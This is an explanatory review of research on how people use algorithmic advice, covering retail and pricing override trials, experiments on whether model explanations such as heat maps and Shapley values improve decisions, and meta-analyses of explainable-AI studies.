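The experiment compared a readable moving average with an unreadable algorithm that colleagues had helped to build, so it can't separate the effect of opacity from the effect of peer involvement. Tapestry could have asked the same respected allocators to test the moving average and told everyone that they had. To separate the two effects, the company would have needed to test each algorithm with and without known peer involvement, making four versions in all. The experiment also can't show how staff would have treated an unreadable algorithm from an outside supplier, which they might have ignored.

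The algorithms also had different inputs, which could affect overrides even if nobody was overconfident. An allocator who adjusts the three-week average for a promotion adds information the rule leaves out. If she adjusted the machine-learning forecast in the same way, she would count the promotion twice. A sensible allocator should therefore overrule the average more often. This is true even when the two algorithms perform similarly overall, because they can make equally large errors on different products. The worse results suggest that many of the overrides were mistakes, but some of the gap in acceptance may have been reasonable.

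A fairer test of readability would give both algorithms the same inputs. An additive model fitted to 16 weeks of sales, promotions and holidays would let allocators see how much the forecast already allows for a promotion. That might prevent the double counting, or it might give allocators more parts of the forecast to dispute. A weighted average of three numbers is close to the simplest forecast a retailer could use, so the experiment doesn't show how staff would respond to a more complex model that they could still interpret.

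The number of people also matters. Ten decision-makers took part in the interviews, all from one company, so even thousands of shipments would show precisely how these allocators behaved, but not how allocators elsewhere would. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on the design of such trials, classifies them by whether chance assigns the algorithm to individual cases, to decision-makers or to groups of decision-makers, and by whether researchers measured how the effect changes as people see more recommendations. Both points apply here. Tapestry divided decisions between the algorithms, and an allocator who uses both can compare them, so a bad week with one may change how she treats the other. Staff might also learn over several months which of their corrections work.

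### When does accepting advice pay?

A high acceptance rate is only good if the advice beats what the person would have done instead. Let A be the average loss if staff always follow the algorithm, and s the share of recommendations they overrule. On the overruled cases, let h be the average loss from the staff's decisions and a the loss the algorithm's advice would have caused. The average loss is then

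A + s × (h − a).

Suppose two algorithms each lose an average of 10 sales per decision, and staff overrule 40% of one's recommendations and 10% of the other's. The table shows the average loss if the staff's own figures lose three more sales per decision than the recommendations they replace, and if they lose three fewer.

| Staff's figures on overruled cases | Overrule 40% | Overrule 10% |
|---|---|---|
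| Lose 3 more sales than the advice | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| Lose 3 fewer sales than the advice | 8.8 | 9.7 |

Tapestry's results resemble the first row. If its allocators had been better than the algorithms at spotting errors, the interpretable algorithm would have produced better results, because staff overruled it more often.

*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper, suggests another reason why hiding an algorithm's reasoning could raise acceptance. It distinguishes two causes of disagreement. The algorithm may have picked up a fact that the person overlooked, or both may have the same facts and weigh them differently. People defer to the algorithm more easily in the first case, because admitting an oversight is less painful than admitting poor judgement. In the paper's model, the person follows the algorithm whenever she thinks it is more likely right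 than wrong, and an overlooked fact is stronger evidence that it is right than a difference in weighing.

In an invented example, an allocator disagrees with an algorithm's recommendation on whether to send a store more coats. She believes the algorithm is right 80% of the time when its recommendation reflects something she missed, and 40% of the time when it only weighs the same facts differently.

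| Cause of disagreement | Her estimate that the algorithm is right | If she sees the reasons | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact she missed | 80% | Follows | Follows |
| Different weighing of the same facts | 40% | Refuses | Follows |

If the two causes are equally common and she can't tell them apart, she puts the algorithm's chance of being right at 60%, so she always follows it. Hiding the reasons therefore makes the algorithm more persuasive, but if her estimates are accurate, she is right only 60% of the time, compared with 70% when she sees the reasons. Hiding them helps if she is overconfident. For example, if the algorithm is really right in 70% of the disagreements over weighing, she is right 55% of the time when she sees the reasons and 75% when she doesn't.

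Li, Li and colleagues instead derive an improvement in accuracy from career concerns. An employee may refuse good advice because deferring to a machine makes her look dispensable. When the machine's reasons are hidden, even skilled colleagues defer more often, so deferring carries less stigma. Li, Li and colleagues also argue that opacity can lead people to investigate more, because inspecting the algorithm's evidence is no longer a way to settle a disagreement. This idea fits Tapestry poorly, since Brown reports that staff did not question the machine-learning algorithm. The theory is compatible with the rest of the result, but nobody has tested it on Tapestry's data.

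### Changing only the explanation

Few organisations have run experiments that could settle such questions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes field experiments on automated decision systems as "still a nascent effort", with few of high quality. One trial, reported in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), kept the model the same and varied whether staff saw an explanation of it. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović worked with a public employment agency in a European country from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors there rate each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high.

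All counsellors in the trial saw a rating from a boosted-tree model with 95 inputs. Counsellors at three of the six job centres also saw the six inputs with the most influence on the rating, according to Shapley values. For a high rating, these were the inputs that raised the risk most, while for a medium rating they were three that raised it and three that lowered it. Each counsellor then kept or overrode the rating and reported their confidence in the final assessment on a scale from 1 to 5.

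The researchers inferred counsellors' beliefs from the facts about candidates that strongly influenced counsellors' final ratings or led them to override the model consistently in one direction. When an explanation listed facts that counsellors already regarded as strong causes of unemployment, their relative confidence in the assessment rose. This is confirmation bias, because a familiar reason does not make a prediction more accurate. A counsellor may also take "aged 56 or over" in an explanation as proof that age is keeping the candidate out of work, when it only describes what moved the model's rating.

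*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) also reports on a field experiment at a public employment service. It argues that an explanation can focus a counsellor's attention on the one fact that conflicts with their beliefs, so that the counsellor gives that fact too much weight and overlooks others that matter.

The 2022 trial isolates the effect of explanations much better than Tapestry's experiment. But it randomly assigned whole job centres, and there are only 20 ways to pick three centres out of six. If researchers compared only the centres' averages, even the most extreme result would have a one in 20 probability of arising by chance. Wan and colleagues argue that the centres were comparable and that differences between them are very unlikely to explain the pattern. Their main outcome was also confidence, which doesn't directly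 measure whether unemployed people got the right help.

A lending experiment gives a more favourable picture of overrides. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, summarises a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The study had four conditions, which varied in how much information the decision required and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four. The gain was larger when evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and overrode it because of them. Looking for faults in an algorithm is therefore not always overconfident. It helped the loan evaluators because the inconsistencies they acted on pointed to real errors.

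### Do managers' overrides make money?

Other field studies kept the algorithm's readability fixed and examined what happened when staff overrode the algorithm. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, ran an experiment at a car parts retailer. Overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the algorithm's decisions overall, according to the May 2020 working paper. Merchants did better than the algorithm on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

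In a later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025), also in American car parts, people could adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Profit rose by 4.92% on average, according to the same special-issue introduction. The gains were greatest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. The result may have been better than in the earlier trial because people supplied what they knew about demand and left the stock calculation to the algorithm, though the trials may also have differed in other ways.

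In both trials, people helped most where past sales were probably a poor guide. Tapestry's allocators lowered sales when they overruled the readable rule, even though they might be expected to add value with fashion goods, which sell for only a short time. Separate results for new and established products might resolve this discrepancy, but Brown's account has none.

Letting staff contribute also seems to make them more willing to accept the result. Kawaguchi ran a field experiment with a beverage vending machine business, where an algorithm recommended which products to stock. Workers were on average reluctant to follow it, but became more willing once it took account of their own forecasts. This resembles the peer involvement at Tapestry, except that here the workers contributed directly to the recommendations. Liu and colleagues (2023) also found signs of peer influence in a field study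 of ridesharing drivers, who were less likely to go where an algorithm suggested if the advice contradicted their own experience or what other drivers were doing.

Some overrides have little to do with trust. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used records of seven clearance sales campaigns to study how managers at the fashion retailer Zara responded to recommended prices. Most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check, according to an IESE Business School article on the study. Zara then began to give managers feedback that was easier to interpret, showing how much revenue their own prices had earned. Those who had overridden the system most started to follow it more. A company could provide this kind of feedback even if its pricing model were a black box.

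Garcia and colleagues (2025) found the opposite habit among hotel managers, who too often did nothing. The managers used a pricing system in which leaving a price unchanged took almost no effort. They knew useful things that the algorithm did not, but they updated prices too rarely, and the hotels lost revenue. The system's recommendations were exaggerated to prompt more frequent updates. The researchers concluded that letting the algorithm set every price would substantially improve the outcome. The study analysed existing records and used a theoretical model, so it is weaker evidence than a trial.

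Managers choose which cases to override, so comparing the products they changed with those they left alone would not show how much an override helps or hurts. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues avoid this problem in two pricing experiments, the first of which covers 32,000 products in 12 countries. Managers propose changes to the algorithm's prices, and the experiment varies whether the changes take effect. When a change is blocked, the product keeps the algorithm's price, so the company can compare managers' prices with the algorithm's on products that managers wanted to reprice. This comparison directly estimates h − a in the formula above. A fashion company could do the same with shipments. It could also show the algorithm's reasons for a random half of its recommendations to find out whether seeing them leads staff to make better overrides or only more of them.

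## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a model's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Some studies instead compare people who see both with people who see neither, which credits the explanation with the prediction's benefit. Suppose people get 70% of cases right on their own, 80% with a prediction, and 81% with a prediction and an explanation. Such a study would find an 11-point improvement, but only one point would come from the explanation. The field trial at European job centres used the right comparison, although its main outcome was confidence. Most other evidence comes from controlled experiments, many with paid online participants.

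### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear regression. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs and either visible or hidden weights. The fifth had no model.

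The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The eight-input model kept these weights and added six more. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all ordinary apartments. The groups with a model therefore differed only in how the model appeared on the screen.

For each of 12 test apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it, u their final estimate and a the actual price, the three measures are

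simulation error = |m − g|, deviation = |m − u|, and prediction error = |a − u|.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with an eight-input model whose weights were hidden. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions. On ordinary apartments, all four groups with a model did better than the group without one.

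The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each of the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights, including this one, corrected the error less than people who could not. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one.

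A second experiment, with 750 people, used prices divided by ten to match typical American home prices and produced similar results. In both experiments, the visible eight-input model did worst on all three measures for ordinary apartments, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

These results count against the view that readable models lead to better decisions, because few models are easier to read than one with two weights. But the participants were not property experts, and they were paid the same amount regardless of accuracy. Reading the model did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing the large weight on bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. A readable model can therefore help a developer look for faults in advance, even if it doesn't help someone who prices one apartment after another.

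### Heat maps for inspectors and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found a much larger benefit from explanations of images. (Senoner also worked on the Swiss chip-factory study.) In their first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker had a picture of a faultless board and an algorithm's quality score for each image, from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the areas where the algorithm suspected a fault. The analysis covers 48 workers and excludes six who ran out of time and two who approved every board.

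In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They too saw a score, with or without a heat map. The main measure in both experiments was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty cases caught and the share of healthy cases passed.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
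| Factory, balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory, defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Radiology, balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology, x-rays with lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |

Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among factory workers (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). They did not slow people down. Factory workers took about five seconds per board with or without the heat maps.

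Most of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. The algorithm was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. Workers with only the score overruled 6.5% of the algorithm's correct predictions, or about 13 boards, compared with 1.4%, or about three boards, for those with heat maps. Workers with heat maps also caught more of the algorithm's errors (96.9%, compared with 86.4%), but with only five errors to catch, this prevented only about half a mistake per worker.

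Radiologists with heat maps caught fewer of the algorithm's errors than those without (50.8% versus 57.7%). They did better overall because they raised fewer false alarms (on about 23% of healthy x-rays, versus 32%). The two experiments are therefore good evidence that heat maps can stop people from overruling an accurate algorithm, but much weaker evidence that they help people catch its mistakes. An experiment with an algorithm that was wrong more often would be a better test of whether heat maps help people catch mistakes.

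### How a heat map is made

The radiologists' heat maps came from a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high numbers wherever the filter's pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method that turns these grids into a heat map:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aᵏ from the last convolutional layer, which still record where in the image each pattern appears.
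2. Calculate how much a small increase in each cell of each map would raise the score y for the outcome in question, such as "lesion".
3. Average these effects over the Z cells of each map, which gives the map a weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results, and replace negative values with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
5. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

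An invented network with two feature maps of four cells each shows the arithmetic.

| Cell | Map 1 (weight 0.5) | Map 2 (weight −0.2) | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top right corner lights up. The first pattern also appears at the bottom right, but the second pattern cancels it out there. In two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was only 14 cells by 14, so the map is blurry. The map also shows which areas supported the network's answer, but not what in those areas supported it.

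According to a supplement by Senoner and colleagues, the factory's algorithm scored each board by its similarity to pictures of faultless boards, and the heat map coloured the pixels that differed most. This method did not require a neural network.

A worker can check a coloured spot without understanding the algorithm, by looking at the same place on the reference picture and seeing whether a component is missing. To check a weight of $350,000 per bathroom, a person has to know what another bathroom is worth in this apartment, which is a large part of the original problem. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people online, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the factory workers, which suggests that checking the spot took little expertise.

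The researchers say that the heat map added nothing to the algorithm's prediction, since both groups saw the same score. But it showed workers where to look, which a single number cannot do. A map that marked likely defects without reflecting how the algorithm reached its score might have helped just as much, so the improvement is not evidence that the maps were faithful. The improvement may also not carry over to tables of business data, because no single part of a loan file, for example, shows whether the borrower will default.

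### The average over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 33 studies in which people made yes-or-no decisions or others that could be scored as right or wrong. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, Haag converts each result to a standardised effect size:

g = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of people's scores,

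with a small correction for studies with few participants. If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained and unexplained advice, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
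| The same, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, explained advice would beat no advice by about 5 points but would beat unexplained advice by less than one. Gains from explanations were larger in the weaker studies, which often had unclear random assignment or excluded participants after the experiment had started. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect of explanations was not statistically significant. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review of nine articles, also found that explanations had no effect beyond that of the prediction.

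The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

To keep the results comparable, Haag excluded experiments that asked for continuous estimates (such as apartment prices), showed explanations only after the decision, or asked people to predict the model's output. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same person worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can affect the next. The analysis could not test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, because most studies did not report the necessary figures.

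Explanations may have large benefits in particular settings even though the average benefit is small. The published test statistics from the heat-map experiments imply effects of roughly 1.0 in the factory and 0.5 among radiologists. But such results are unusual. When Haag removed five outlying estimates from the comparison with unexplained advice, the average stayed at about 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared.

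### Trusting the advice too much

One proposed reason for the small average is over-reliance, or accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. An explanation may help someone spot a mistake, but it may also make the AI look more competent than it is. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities with 200 people who classified prices with an AI's advice. Some of them also saw which inputs had influenced each recommendation. The study measured how often people gave up a correct initial judgement for a wrong recommendation, and how often they did the opposite.

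Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. When the AI was wrong, perceived transparency was directly associated with people giving up fewer of their correct judgements. But it was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with giving up more. No similar pattern appeared when the AI was right. The experiment varied only whether people saw explanations, not how much they trusted the AI or held it responsible, so it can't establish that these associations are causal.

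### Too much to look at

Information overload could explain why seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its prediction for the three-bathroom apartment. Another possible explanation is that participants in the first two apartment experiments could see their own guess at the model's prediction while they gave their final estimate. People who understood the model well guessed high for this unusual apartment, which may have raised their final estimates.

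In the fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues removed the guessing step and gave 800 people the two-input model, with its weights either visible or hidden. Half of them also saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when the message was shown. This fits the idea that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

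An organisation could add warnings like this to its own system, but it would need a second model to detect unusual cases. The experiment didn't need one because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A detector would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones, and staff might start to ignore its warnings.

### Changed beliefs about the task

Explanations can also change how people think the world works. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues (2023) in which explanations of the AI's predictions changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information. In some cases their decisions got worse. Similarly, a lender's staff who saw many explanations that stressed recent credit requests might start to give those requests more weight in their own judgements, including for applicants the model had never scored. This would help if the model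 had found a real pattern and do harm if it had not.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it is not worth the effort. A simplified version of their argument is that a person checks when

q × v > c,

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, v is what it is worth to correct a mistake, and c is the cost of checking. With a 20% chance of a mistake and 50 cents for a correct answer, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If it takes more than that, accepting the advice is reasonable, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

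Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because the explanations did not make the AI's answers easier to check. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's written explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed calories for each ingredient, which were as hard to judge as the total.

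In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they accepted the AI's wrong answers about equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance, because following an explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow, and it also fell when correct answers earned higher pay. People also put a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to understand.

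The factory and apartment experiments both fit this account. Factory workers could check a coloured spot in seconds, while in the apartment experiments checking was hard and accuracy earned nothing extra. But anyone can verify a maze's exit by following the path. In lending or stock planning, even a very clear explanation leaves the main uncertainty unresolved, because nobody yet knows whether the borrower will repay or the coats will sell.

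### Knowing when to hand over a decision

People may also learn something about themselves from an explanation. Psychologists use the term metacognition for people's monitoring of their own thinking, including their sense of how likely they are to be right. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports an experiment in which 149 German estate agents each estimated the listing prices of four apartments. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10%. Beforehand, the agents decided for each apartment whether to rely on their own estimate or delegate to an AI whose prediction they could not see. Some agents first saw plots, based on Shapley values, of how each input generally affected the AI's predictions.

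| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share correct | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual share correct | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 43.3 | 29.3 |

The explanations reduced overconfidence by about a third. Most of the change came from lower expectations, and the small rise in accuracy was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether loans would be repaid. Across both experiments, people who had seen explanations delegated more often and more effectively.

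When only about one estimate in nine is correct, almost anything that lowers participants' confidence will bring it closer to their actual accuracy. However, the effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own, which suggests that the explanations did more than make everyone cautious. Explanations could still mislead an expert, who might see that an AI relied on a false pattern and wrongly lose confidence in their own better judgement.

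*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) points to a similar process in people without medical training reading radiology reports. Explanations reduced errors when they prompted readers to monitor their own understanding, even with some wrong recommendations.

### Learning from outcomes

People can only learn when to trust an AI if they find out whether it was right, and most experiments don't tell them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session with 30 cases and no practice.

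Berger and colleagues compared people working with an AI to the better of the person alone and the AI alone. This is a harder test than Haag's, because advice that helps people can still leave them performing worse than the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the average effect was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

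The positive figure is based on only 24 results. No study randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave it may also have differed in other ways, although the pattern held when the researchers controlled for other features one at a time. An experiment that varied both feedback and explanations would provide much stronger evidence.

Feedback is also easier to arrange in some jobs than in others. A factory can test a circuit board soon after a worker approves it. In the home-equity data, a loan's outcome took up to two years to appear, and refused applicants had no outcome to record. Loan staff could practise on past cases, but only on approved loans.

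### Asking for a judgement first

A simple way to make people think about a case is to ask for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they knew that they would receive any advice. They then saw a prediction for each apartment and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the prediction:

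weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ and u₂ are the first and final estimates. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-input model as to the hidden eight-input one. They also gave about the same weight to the hidden model when its label was "Human Expert".

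This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's predictions for unusual apartments. Making their own estimate first may have led them to notice the odd combination of rooms. But this compares separate experiments, which also differed in the amount of training and in whether people had to guess the model's prediction. Estimating first also doubles the number of estimates. For a factory worker who spends five seconds on each board, the extra judgement could take up much of the working day.

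Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, slow people down, for instance by making them wait to see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which such designs made people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on correct advice. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a delay leads people to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also 5 more of every 100 correct ones. The table shows the effect on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

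| Accuracy of the AI | Mistakes avoided | Mistakes added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 30 | 50 fewer mistakes |
| 90% | 20 | 45 | 25 more mistakes |

With these numbers, the delay helps only if the AI is right less than 80% of the time. An organisation would have to measure both rates on its own staff. Asking staff which design they prefer would be a poor substitute, because in the study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.
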